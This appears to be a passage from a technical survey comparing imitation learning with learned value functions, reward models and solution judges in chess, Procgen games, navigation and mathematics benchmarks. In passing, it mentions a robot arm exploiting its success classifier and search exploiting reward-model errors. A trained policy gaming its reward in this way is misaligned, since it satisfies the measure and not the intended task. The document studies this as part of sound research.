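Mészáros and colleagues also tested whether the cloned policy knew the rules, separately from whether it chose good moves. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can occur in real games through pawn promotion. They then tested the policy on these and on stranger positions, without restricting it to legal moves.

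| Positions | Move was legal | Move was Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Randomly placed knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The last row includes boards with as many as 15 white knights. No game can produce those, since promoting all eight pawns would give a player only ten. The policy still made a legal move nine times out of ten, but it chose Stockfish's move only 2% of the time, and only 14% of its moves were among Stockfish's ten best. White has so many pieces on these boards that several moves may win, so the 2% is partly low because the test counts only Stockfish's exact move.

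In 695 of 959 Chess960 starting positions, the policy began by moving the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares forward, as is common in standard chess. Stockfish made one of those two moves in 267. The policy's moves are not necessarily mistakes, since many first moves are reasonable, but it adapted its choice to the pieces behind the pawns much less than Stockfish did.

In *Horde*, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The policy finished last against five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants, with a relative Elo of −350. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The 45 comes from the results table. The paper's text gives 76, which is the total for both colours.) Its Lichess rating in Horde was 1178, better than only 8% of players.

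The policy's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. If the errors were independent, the policy would attempt at least one illegal move in about 3%, 23% and 81% of games where it had to make 40 moves, respectively.

### Scores for moves that do not exist

Ruoss and colleagues similarly tested whether a cloned policy and an action-value network had learned the rules. Their players normally consider only legal moves, but here the researchers had each network rank all 1,968 moves and checked whether the top-ranked move was legal. They used 1,000 positions from each of three sources.

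| Positions | Cloned policy | Action-value network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard openings | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Puzzles | 99.6% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary test positions | 99.5% | 0.5% |

A random choice among the 1,968 moves would be legal about 1.5% of the time, so the action-value network did worse than chance on two of the three sets. Many of the positions were of a familiar kind, but the moves were outside its training.

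The difference follows from the two losses. A cloned policy's probabilities must add up to one, so each training example that raises the probability of the recorded move lowers the others, including those of every illegal move. During training, the action-value network receives one position and one legal move at a time. Stockfish has no value for an illegal move, so training never corrects the network's score for one. When the program then looks for the highest score among moves that include more than 1,900 illegal ones, a single score that is too high can make it choose an illegal move. In a balanced opening, an illegal move needs a predicted winning chance of little more than 50% to beat the best legal move. In a puzzle, the right move may score close to 100%, which could explain why the network did slightly better on puzzles.

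Ruoss and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because their player only has to score legal moves, and the rules of chess provide a complete list of those. With that list, the same kind of network beats the cloned policy. The robot arm that exploited its success classifier had no such list of movements that the classifier could score reliably.

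## Unseen game levels and rooms: where imitation holds up

A chess program can ignore its value network's untrained scores because the rules list every legal move. A program that learns a video game from recordings can't rule out actions this way, because every button works in every state. The recordings show only some of these choices, so the learned values of the others may be badly wrong. Several methods guard against these errors, but plain behaviour cloning usually scores higher than they do on new game levels.

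In most of these experiments, the game supplies the true reward and the program learns a value function from it, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned reward models.

### The trouble with buttons nobody pressed

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded play, without any new practice. Each record contains a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The standard approach trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate action values, using the target

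target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all actions a′.

Suppose a jump over a pit earns nothing immediately and leads to a state where the recorded player always ran right, and running right there is worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the correct target for the jump is 4.5. But the target is computed from the highest estimated value across all buttons, including those nobody pressed in that state. If the network outputs 9 for one of them, the target becomes 8.1, and later updates pass the inflated value back to earlier states. An agent that could play the game would press the button, gain nothing and correct the estimate, but the error can persist when training uses only fixed recordings, because the agent never tries the button.

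Three widely used methods limit the damage. *Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) considers only actions that the data contain for a given state. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) adds a penalty that lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions, to counter overestimation. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action. It fits a state value V to the values of recorded actions, giving more weight to those above V than to those below. If two equally common actions are worth 10 and 0, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, V settles at 8 rather than the ordinary average of 5, because 0.8 × (10 − 8) = 0.2 × (8 − 0).

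### Sixteen games and a web shop

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared these methods with cloning on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates the levels, so layouts and backgrounds vary while the scoring stays the same. For each game, they trained an expert with PPO on 200 levels, recorded a million steps of its play, and trained every method on the same recordings. They then tested the policies on new levels.

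They also included two transformers that take the history of the game as input, as well as the current image. One imitates the expert's actions. The other, the Decision Transformer, also receives the score it should still earn.

On unseen levels, the plain cloned policy had the best score in 12 of the 16 games, although some of its leads were tiny. IQL or CQL scored highest in the other four. Cloning also had the best average on the training levels. No method matched the PPO expert's average on either set of levels.

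Expert recordings favour imitation, so Mediratta and colleagues made a second dataset in which half the play came from an earlier version of the expert that scored half as well. This mix should help value-based methods, because they can distinguish good moves from bad ones, while cloning copies both. When trained and tested on the same single level, the value-based methods matched or beat cloning in most games. When trained on recordings from 200 levels, cloning again had the best average on both seen and unseen levels.

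More varied recordings helped every method. Spreading the same million steps over up to 100,000 levels instead of 200 substantially raised scores on unseen levels. Recording ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels raised them only slightly.

The second task, WebShop, simulates an online shop. The program reads a request, such as one for a blue electric foot grinder under $50, and must find, customise and buy a suitable product. The reward changes with each request. Mediratta and colleagues trained on 398 human demonstrations and tested on 500 new requests. Cloning had a higher average score than BCQ and CQL on both familiar and new requests. BCQ bought a perfect match slightly more often than cloning on familiar requests, but cloning bought one most often on new requests. The new requests did not come from entirely new product categories, so the shift was fairly mild.

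### Higher scores, similar losses

A method can do better on unseen levels simply because it learned the training levels better. Average retention over the 16 games was 0.69 for both cloning and CQL, and 0.64 for IQL. Cloning retained more than IQL in eight games and less in the other eight, and it split the games with CQL evenly too. Mediratta and colleagues also found similar average gaps between seen and unseen levels for all methods with the mixed recordings. Their results favour imitation for getting a higher score, but do not show that it degrades more slowly.

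These figures still need a correction for chance, because random play does not score zero in Procgen. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recorded the scores from random button presses on unseen levels of eight games. The next table shows retention after subtracting those scores from Mediratta and colleagues' results. The correction is approximate, because the two studies used different test levels and the random scores from unseen levels are also subtracted from the results on seen levels.

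| Game | Random play | Cloned policy, seen → unseen | IQL, seen → unseen | Cloned policy's retention | IQL's retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.7 | 20.9 → 17.7 | 24.1 → 22.9 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Fruitbot | −2.7 | 27.4 → 21.2 | 27.5 → 25.2 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Bossfight | 0.1 | 7.2 → 5.9 | 8.5 → 7.6 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Coinrun | 3.3 | 9.5 → 8.3 | 8.5 → 7.7 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Bigfish | 0.8 | 10.9 → 4.4 | 8.2 → 4.9 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
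| Dodgeball | 0.5 | 4.0 → 1.0 | 2.7 → 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Miner | 1.2 | 12.4 → 7.9 | 8.5 → 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 7.8 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 0.6 | below 0 | below 0 |

IQL retained more in six of these eight games, though the difference in Dodgeball is too small to mean much. In Heist, both methods did worse than random play on new levels, so the cloned policy's raw retention of 0.31 wrongly suggests that some of its skill survived.

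Miner is the clearest win for cloning, but the transformer that also copied the expert's actions fell from 11.1 to 1.5 there, about as far as the value-based methods did. In this game, the network and its inputs mattered at least as much as the choice between imitating and learning values.

Keshari also found that scores depend on how a policy picks its actions. A policy gives each action a probability, and it can either draw an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. With the same PPO policies on unseen levels of Miner, drawing at random scored 5.9 and taking the top action scored 0.6. In Heist, the scores were 2.9 and 0.5. In Fruitbot, taking the top action did better, scoring 25.8 against 22.9. A policy that always takes its top action may repeat the same failing move forever, whereas drawing at random eventually gets it unstuck.

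This might explain part of cloning's lead, because value-based methods often take the action with the highest estimate. BCQ, CQL and IQL all did badly in Miner and Heist, where always taking the top action hurt Keshari's policies. But in Fruitbot, where taking the top action helped, IQL beat cloning while BCQ and CQL did clearly worse than cloning. Testing every method with and without always taking the top action would show how much of the difference comes from the learned values.

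### Does caution cause the failures?

Mediratta and colleagues suspect that the value-based methods are too cautious. These methods avoid unrecorded actions, so they may fall back on poor behaviour in a new level, while a cloned policy can copy what the expert did in the most similar recorded state. They did not test this explanation.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that how cautious a method is matters less than whether it is equally cautious in equivalent situations. Their example is a two-jointed arm that must move its hand to the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, a quarter-turn apart. In testing, it can be anywhere on the circle, and the correct movements from each position are the same apart from a rotation.

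Suppose two movements are worth 10 and 8 at each of the four points. If pessimism subtracts 100 from both values at every point, the better movement keeps the same lead. Now suppose the recordings rarely show the better movement at the northern point, and pessimism subtracts 1 from its value there and nothing elsewhere. The better movement still has the higher value at all four points, but the network has learned a false difference between north and the other points, which can affect its choices between the points.

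Weltevrede and colleagues prove that symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily large without harming performance at new positions, if the best action is better than the others by a large enough margin. They also construct cases in which mild asymmetric pessimism is certain to fail. In the arm simulation, the network did nearly as well as possible at new positions even when symmetric pessimism was ten times the largest possible return. It never did better with asymmetric pessimism, and its performance worsened as that pessimism increased.

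Their remedy trains the policy to choose matching actions in rotated copies of the same state. For both IQL and CQL, this worked better than the usual method, which adds rotated copies to the recordings. The remedy requires a designer who knows the symmetry, as with the state-only rewards for the disabled ant. The proofs also assume an infinitely wide network whose policy is already optimal in training. In Procgen, the value-based methods often scored well below the expert even on levels they had trained on, so asymmetric caution can't be the whole explanation.

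In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without letting it play the real game. Using recordings of expert, mediocre and random play, they trained one network to predict the next image from earlier images and actions, and another to predict the reward. The policy then practised in the game simulated by these networks. Training revisited starting points where the outcome had been better than the policy's value function had predicted, since the policy had the most to learn from these.

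On unseen levels of seven Procgen games, these policies did significantly better than earlier offline methods. So a learned reward can help a policy generalise in Procgen if the policy practises with it. The practice began from recorded states, though, and the policy acted without the reward network at test time. Güzel and colleagues therefore tested how well the trained policy transfers to unseen levels, but not how well the reward network scores them.

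### Good values, poor use of them

A value-based method can also fail because its policy uses accurate values poorly. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible faults: inaccurate values, a poor method for turning values into a policy, and a policy that acts badly in states outside the recordings.

They studied methods that first train the value function and then derive a policy from it, so they could change each part separately. One common way to derive the policy, *advantage-weighted regression*, is behaviour cloning with larger weights on actions that the value function rates above average. Another is to train the policy to choose the actions with the highest values, with a penalty for straying from recorded behaviour. The second did as well as or better than the first in 15 of 16 combinations of task and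 value-learning method.

The choice of recipe could change scores a lot, even when the values were learned the same way. Switching from weighted cloning to the second recipe raised a simulated runner's score from 78 to 131, and raised the score of an ant-like robot that had to reach goals in a maze from 37 to 58. A third recipe, best-of-n applied to a cloned policy's actions, scored 89 with the runner and 51 in the maze. A poor score for a value-based method may therefore be weak evidence about the quality of its values.

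To look for the third fault, Park and colleagues distinguished a policy's accuracy in recorded states from its accuracy in the states it reaches by itself. For example, a robot's direction might be off by 2 degrees in recorded states and by 20 degrees in states its own mistakes have led it to. More training on the recordings can only correct the 2-degree error. Park and colleagues found that current methods often choose nearly the best actions in recorded states, and that inaccuracy in new states limits their performance.

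One remedy was to collect recordings that cover more states, even if the play is worse. The other was to use the value function during the test to adjust the policy towards higher-value actions as the robot entered new states. This improved performance, so the value function must have held useful information about those states that the policy had not learned.

This supports the idea that value estimates extrapolate better than policies, but only in a limited sense. Even very inaccurate values can improve a policy if they rank some better action above the current one. The policy that extrapolated worse was also derived from the value function rather than cloned from an expert, and the new states came mostly from drift in a familiar environment. On a new Procgen level, the change in scenery affects the value function too, so adjusting the policy to its estimates could make the policy worse.

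### Finding a way through unfamiliar rooms

Song's navigation study, in which a PPO policy beat a cloned one from new starting points, also tested both policies in buildings that were not used in training. The agent receives camera images and the direction and distance to a goal. It can move forward a quarter of a metre, turn by 10 degrees or stop. Training used 2,000 start-goal pairs in each of four indoor scenes, and the tests added 14 new scenes. The cloned policy learned from the shortest path for each training pair.

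Song measured both the success rate and *SPL*, short for success weighted by path length:

SPL = average of S · l / max(p, l)

Here S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the path taken. An agent that reaches 90% of its goals by routes 25% longer than necessary has an SPL of 72%, the same as an agent that reaches 72% of its goals by the shortest path.

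On the pairs used in training, the cloned policy reached about 96% in both success rate and SPL, and its SPL was 13 points higher than PPO's. PPO was ahead on both measures on new pairs in the same scenes and in new scenes, so the cloned policy's performance dropped more. Doubling the cloned policy's demonstrations nearly closed the gap in SPL, but PPO still had a much higher success rate. When the cloned policy succeeded, it took the shortest path, whereas PPO also reached some goals by detours.

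Song attributes the remaining gap to *stitching*, which means combining parts of separate runs. Suppose an agent has walked from the hall to the kitchen on one run and from the kitchen to the bedroom on another. A value function can connect the two, because the kitchen's high value on the second run raises the value of heading there on the first. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) explains why one form of cloning lacks this ability. During training, each goal comes from later in the same recorded run, so the policy is never trained to go from the hall to the bedroom and does poorly on such combinations.

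Drift could also explain the result. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so the cloned policy never saw how to recover from one, whereas PPO made many during training. In the tests, Song sampled each action from the policy's probabilities, which would occasionally push the cloned policy off its path. Training it on corrections for those situations, as DAgger does, would help separate the two explanations. Song expects PPO's lead to remain even with unlimited demonstrations of shortest paths, but a single doubling is not enough evidence for that.

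PPO's value function helped to train the policy, but the policy acted alone in the tests, so the experiment does not show that a learned judge copes better with new rooms. PPO also received the true reward, part of which measured at every step how much closer the agent had come to the goal along walkable paths. PPO failed completely without this part, which required a complete map of each training scene to compute. In Procgen, the PPO expert also outperformed all the methods that only had recordings. Practice with a correct reward worked better than copying in both studies, but neither shows whether a learned reward would have been good enough.

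### Learning the reward itself in Procgen

Reward models avoid some of the value functions' difficulties. A value network's targets include its own estimates, so one error can spread to many states, whereas a reward model usually learns from direct labels or comparisons. But a search can exploit errors in either. Reward models may also need varied training levels, as value functions do, since the robot arm's learned speed reward transferred much better after training on several chores.

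Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick tested learned rewards directly in Procgen in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, a project from the 2020 AI Safety Camp for early-career researchers. They used T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked recordings. T-REX cuts the recordings into short clips and trains the reward model to give a higher total reward to a clip from the better recording. This multiplies the training data, but some labels are wrong because a good game can contain a bad few seconds.

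The team recorded PPO agents of varying skill on 2,000 levels of each of four games. They trained reward models on 9 to 1,000 recordings and tested them on recordings from other levels. The models often identified the better of two clips, but the correlation between predicted and true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative. New policies trained on the learned rewards played very poorly.

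Plots of the predicted reward suggested a reason. The reward started negative and gradually increased over each recording, whatever happened in the game. The models seemed to have learned little except to give later moments higher rewards. Makiievskyi and colleagues suspected that the models used the background to estimate the time. In the video reward model ReWiND, frame numbers are hidden from the model to try to block this shortcut.

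Labelling the clips with their true rewards improved the models considerably, so the rankings had probably given them too little information. One fault remained in Fruitbot, where the player gains points for fruit and loses them for other items. The learned reward rose when the agent collected fruit but did not fall when it hit something else. Adding more recordings of bad play did not fix this, and the team could not rule out a programming error.

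These experiments were unfinished and don't establish that the rewards failed because the levels were new. A reward that mostly measures elapsed time would be a poor guide on the training levels too. To check whether changing levels were the problem, the team built fixed sequences of levels like those in older games, but had no solid results from them. They did not train a cloned policy on the same recordings.

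## Mathematics and code: judges trained on easy problems, tested on hard ones

Mathematics allows a closer comparison of judges and imitators than the Procgen experiments did, because competition problems come with difficulty ratings and answers that a program can check. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained some language models to solve easy problems and others to judge solutions to them, then tested both on harder problems. They conclude that judges generalise better than solvers. Their judges helped with hard problems, but the experiments don't measure how much accuracy the judges lost. Later work that measures this directly found large losses.

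### Outcome judges, process judges and a weighted vote

The problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Their solvers were Llemma models, language models for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on worked solutions from either PRM800K or MetaMath. For PRM800K, GPT-4 wrote the solutions and people labelled each step. For MetaMath, ChatGPT wrote the solutions and the step labels came from an automatic method called Math-Shepherd.

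An *outcome reward model* learns from whole solutions, which count as correct if the final answer is right. A *process reward model* learns from step labels and estimates the probability p that each step is correct. For voting, Sun and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a solution with n steps:

r = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.1 multiply to 0.09, so one doubtful step is enough to give a whole solution a low score. The researchers also trained a judge on both kinds of label, and this combined judge worked best with PRM800K.

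*Majority voting* needs no judge. The solver writes many solutions, and the most common answer wins. *Weighted voting* adds up the judge's scores instead:

weight of an answer = Σ r, over all solutions that end with that answer.

In one test problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to go down a hallway, and the question is how long the hallway is. The solver gave the right answer, 10 metres, in 99 solutions, but in 139 it answered 36 metres, which comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 without converting the units. Majority voting picks 36. The judge's scores added up to 23.7 for 10 metres and 11.3 for 36 metres, so weighted voting picks 10. The judge gave the correct solutions an average score of only 0.24, but that was about three times the average for the 36-metre solutions.

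### Solvers that never saw a hard example

The table shows the percentage of test problems that the fine-tuned solvers got right with a single answer. The test has 500 problems from all five levels.

| Solver | All problems, trained on all levels | All problems, trained on easy levels | Hard problems, trained on all levels | Hard problems, trained on easy levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K | 20.6 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 12.2 |
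| 7B, MetaMath | 31.4 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| 34B, PRM800K | 25.6 | 24.8 | not reported | not reported |
| 34B, MetaMath | 35.4 | 32.2 | not reported | not reported |

Leaving the hard examples out of training lowered scores by at most 3.2 points. On the hard problems alone, the smaller solvers did slightly better when those examples were left out. The published percentages imply that the test has 262 hard problems, so these leads are six and three problems and could be due to chance.

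The solvers still did much worse on hard problems than on easy ones. The 7B solver trained on easy PRM800K problems fell from 28.2% to 12.2%, a retention of 0.43. But the 7B MetaMath solver fell from 51.7% to 13.7% even though it was trained on all levels. Most of the drop therefore comes from the difficulty of the problems, not from their absence in training. The same distinction applies to judges, since a long proof is harder to check than a short sum even for a judge trained on long proofs.

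Other solvers also coped well without hard examples. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, on hard data and on none:

gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from training on hard data a model also gets from training on easy data. If a model gets 40% of hard questions right without this training, 60% after training on hard data and 56% after training on easy data, then easy data recovers 80% of the improvement. On four sets of science, trivia and arithmetic questions, easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100%. One of the methods trained a small classifier to score each possible answer, which makes it closer to a judge than to a solver, and the main result held for that method too. Hase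 and colleagues suspect that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They also saw signs of a decline when the test questions were much harder than the training questions.

That decline is the main finding of Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, using a standard formula from educational testing:

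P(correct) = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the question)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of one of the competitors. They sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned solvers on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the difference grew. When the difference was large, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one.

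Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work, including that of Sun and colleagues, overestimated transfer because it relied on human ideas of difficulty. In their MATH data, the number of reasoning steps had almost no correlation (−0.08) with difficulty for models. But in Sun and colleagues' test, solvers' success more than halved between easy and hard problems, so the human levels clearly mattered there. Kordi and colleagues' MATH groups also had only about 132 questions each, so a lack of data may explain some of the weak transfer. The study gives a reason to doubt solvers, but it trained no reward models, so it doesn't show that judges would do better.

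Solvers can also fail when only the form of a problem changes. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) wrote the same planning problems as code, as graphs and in plain language. Training on code or graphs alone did not reliably improve performance on the plain-language version. The researchers did not test judges either.

### What the easy-trained judges added

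Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting consistently beat majority voting over the same number of solutions, and by a wider margin on hard problems. The 34B solver and its judge reached 52.5% on the whole test with 1,024 solutions per problem, while majority voting over 256 solutions from the same solver reached 46.0%. Weighted voting also beat best-of-n, perhaps because picking the single highest-scoring solution favors solutions the judge overrates.

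They then used the judges to train the 7B solvers further. The next table gives the percentage of hard problems solved. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm from the robot-arm experiments, and iterative DPO (direct preference optimisation) repeatedly trains the solver on pairs of solutions, one better than the other.

| Further training | Learned judge | PRM800K | MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
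| None | no | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| PPO, easy questions with known answers | no | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| PPO, all questions, answers known only for easy ones | yes | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| PPO, all questions with known answers | no | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| Iterative DPO, easy questions with known answers | yes | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Iterative DPO, all questions, answers known only for easy ones | yes | not reported | 10.7 |
| Iterative DPO, all questions with known answers | yes | 11.5 | 12.2 |

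PPO with the judge raised success on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9% with one dataset (seven more problems) and from 14.9% to 16.0% with the other (three more). Much of this improvement did not need the learned judge. With each dataset, PPO with the judge and the hard questions solved only two more hard problems than PPO on easy questions and their known answers. Adding the judge and the hard questions helped more on easy problems, where success rose by 3.4 and 3.0 percentage points. Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking answers to 500 other problems from all five levels, so there was some supervision on hard problems.

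In the worst result with a judge trained on easy problems, iterative DPO on all questions lowered success on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7%, or from 39 problems to 28. The same method on easy questions alone raised it to 16.0%. When the researchers supplied the correct answers to the hard questions as well, success still fell to 12.2%. PPO without a learned judge also did worse with answers to all questions than with answers to easy ones. Training on the hard questions was apparently harmful in itself, so the judge's mistakes on hard solutions can't explain the whole drop.

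The coding experiment used APPS, a set of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition levels. Sun and colleagues trained solvers and outcome reward models on introductory problems only. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the 34B solver wrote a fully correct program.

| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, solver trained on all levels | 22.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
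| One program, solver trained on introductory level | 21.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge's choice from 16 programs | 30.0 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| At least one of 16 programs correct | 44.0 | 18.3 | 8.0 |

The last row is the best result any judge could achieve. Dividing the judge's result by this ceiling gives 68%, 58% and 38%, which suggests that this judge got worse at picking out correct programs. The same calculation for the 7B solver and judge gives 49%, 54% and 50%, which shows no decline. Neither pattern is reliable, because the competition figures come from very few problems (three out of eight for the larger judge and three out of six for the smaller one).

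### How a worse judge can produce a bigger gain

Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting helps more on hard problems, and infer from this that judges generalise better than solvers. They say they mainly measure a judge by this benefit rather than by its accuracy in checking steps. But as with best-of-n, the benefit also depends on how often the solver is right.

Suppose a solver gets 90% of easy problems right, and a judge chooses between two of its solutions to each problem. If the judge chooses correctly in 90% of the pairs with one correct and one wrong solution, success rises by 7.2 points to 97.2%. On hard problems, suppose the solver succeeds 40% of the time and the judge's accuracy on such pairs drops to 75%. Success then rises by 12 points to 52%, a larger gain even though the judge's error rate is two and a half times as high.

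An experiment with a different type of judge shows why the choice of measure matters. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to check a solution in writing before giving a verdict. A solution's score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, averaged over 32 checks. They trained this judge only on grade-school word problems, but using it to choose among 32 solutions to each MATH problem raised success from 28% to 44.6%. The next table shows its effect in other subjects, with the last column calculated from their figures.

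| Subject | Solver alone | With the judge | Points gained | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 91.1% | 11.0 | 55% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 76.1% | 23.9 | 50% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 56.1% | 8.5 | 16% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 53.5% | 15.6 | 25% |

The judge added more points in abstract algebra than in elementary mathematics, but it removed less than half as large a share of the failures. Neither measure isolates the judge's skill, because no judge can help with a problem when every candidate solution is wrong. The judge that writes out its checks beat one that outputs only a score in all four subjects, by 3.1 and 3.5 points in the two harder subjects and by 0.5 and 1.3 in the two easier ones. Training the judge to write correct solutions as well improved its verdicts, so this kind of judging depends partly on the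 ability to solve the problems.

### Judges tested on their own

A direct test gives the judge a fixed set of solutions and asks where the mistakes are. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions to problems from four sources of increasing difficulty, and experts marked the first wrong step in each. The score, F1, combines a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions (a) with its accuracy on sound ones (b):

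F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that accepts everything has a = 0 and scores zero. The table includes process reward models, as well as general language models that Zheng and colleagues simply prompted to look for errors. Retention is the last score divided by the first.

| Judge | Grade school (GSM8K) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process model, human labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 0.65 |
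| Process model, Skywork 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 0.30 |
| Process model, Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 0.68 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 0.88 |

Every judge lost accuracy, and Skywork's judge lost most of its accuracy. Part of Skywork's drop may come from the test, since Zheng and colleagues used the grade-school problems to set its threshold for a correct step. The model trained on PRM800K, a set of labelled MATH solutions, still scored higher on the grade-school problems, so here too difficulty seems to matter more than familiarity.

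Labels based on final answers also become less reliable as problems get harder. On grade-school problems, 3.5% of solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A method like Math-Shepherd, which rates a step by how often it leads to the right answer, would therefore approve many faulty steps. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) reports that more and better step labels raise scores on this benchmark, so some of the weakness comes from the training data.

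When a judge writes out its checks, the prompt can affect its score as much as the difficulty of the problems does. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored between 36.6 and 69.0 on the same Omni-MATH solutions, depending on the prompt. That 32.4-point gap is larger than the drop from grade-school problems to Omni-MATH for four of the five judges in the table.

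In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted 15 language models to judge solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, among other tasks. On harder problems, the judges rejected correct solutions more often, but there was no clear trend in how well they caught wrong ones. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained an error in the judge's own solution. This weakens the argument that checking avoids the difficulty of solving, although *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can in principle learn to verify without learning to generate.

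Better problem-solving ability helped the judges only up to a point. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy averaged over correct and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of a weak solver's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong solver's, whose mistakes were harder to spot. A judge trained on one solver's errors can therefore become less useful for judging a better solver, even if the problems stay the same.

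In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 1,860 steps in proofs for hard olympiad problems, written by three strong models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these proofs, and the general model Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weakest judges accepted nearly every step. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, and 85.8 when it only had to mark each step as right or wrong. Difficulty alone does not explain the drop from ProcessBench, because the experts graded more strictly and also rejected steps with insufficient justification.

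Pandit and colleagues also offer evidence that checking is easier than solving. When the three models judged their own proofs, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. But a judge that accepted every step would make the two shares equal, so a model only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones to get this result.

Work from 2026 gives more reason to measure judges directly. *PRIME* (2026) tested judges on 2,530 difficult solutions in mathematics and engineering, and found that they often missed flaws in the reasoning. Their accuracy on this test closely predicted how much a solver improved when trained with them (R² above 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) recommends a general-purpose language model over fine-tuned judges for checking more complex kinds of answer, though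 the choice made little difference on a more standard training set. In *VeriGate* (2026), scoring individual steps helped a small solver learn from MATH problems on which all its earlier attempts had failed, where checking only the final answer would give it no reward. The gains carried over to other competition problems, including OlympiadBench.

These measurements confirm that judges can improve solvers on hard problems, but not that judges degrade less than solvers do. F1 scores and percentages of problems solved are in different units, and most of the judges were not trained on the same examples as the solvers. Hase and colleagues' measure could settle the question. Two judges, one trained on easy problems and one on all levels, would score the same solutions to hard problems, with an untrained judge as the baseline. The share of the gap that the easy-trained judge recovers could then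 be compared directly with the solver's. Sun and colleagues ran the solver half of this experiment, but used only easy-trained judges for their votes.

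## One set of preferences, two kinds of model

Experiments with preferences allow a closer comparison than the mathematics tests, because researchers can train one language model to score answers in two ways. An *explicit reward model* has an extra output that gives each answer a score. An *implicit reward model* is a policy that writes text, and its scores come from the probabilities it assigns to answers. Researchers train both on the same pairs of answers with the same loss, and measure how accurately each ranks answers. The explicit model usually ranks reworded answers more accurately, but the implicit one is sometimes more accurate on new subjects, and researchers disagree about why.

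### How a policy implies a reward

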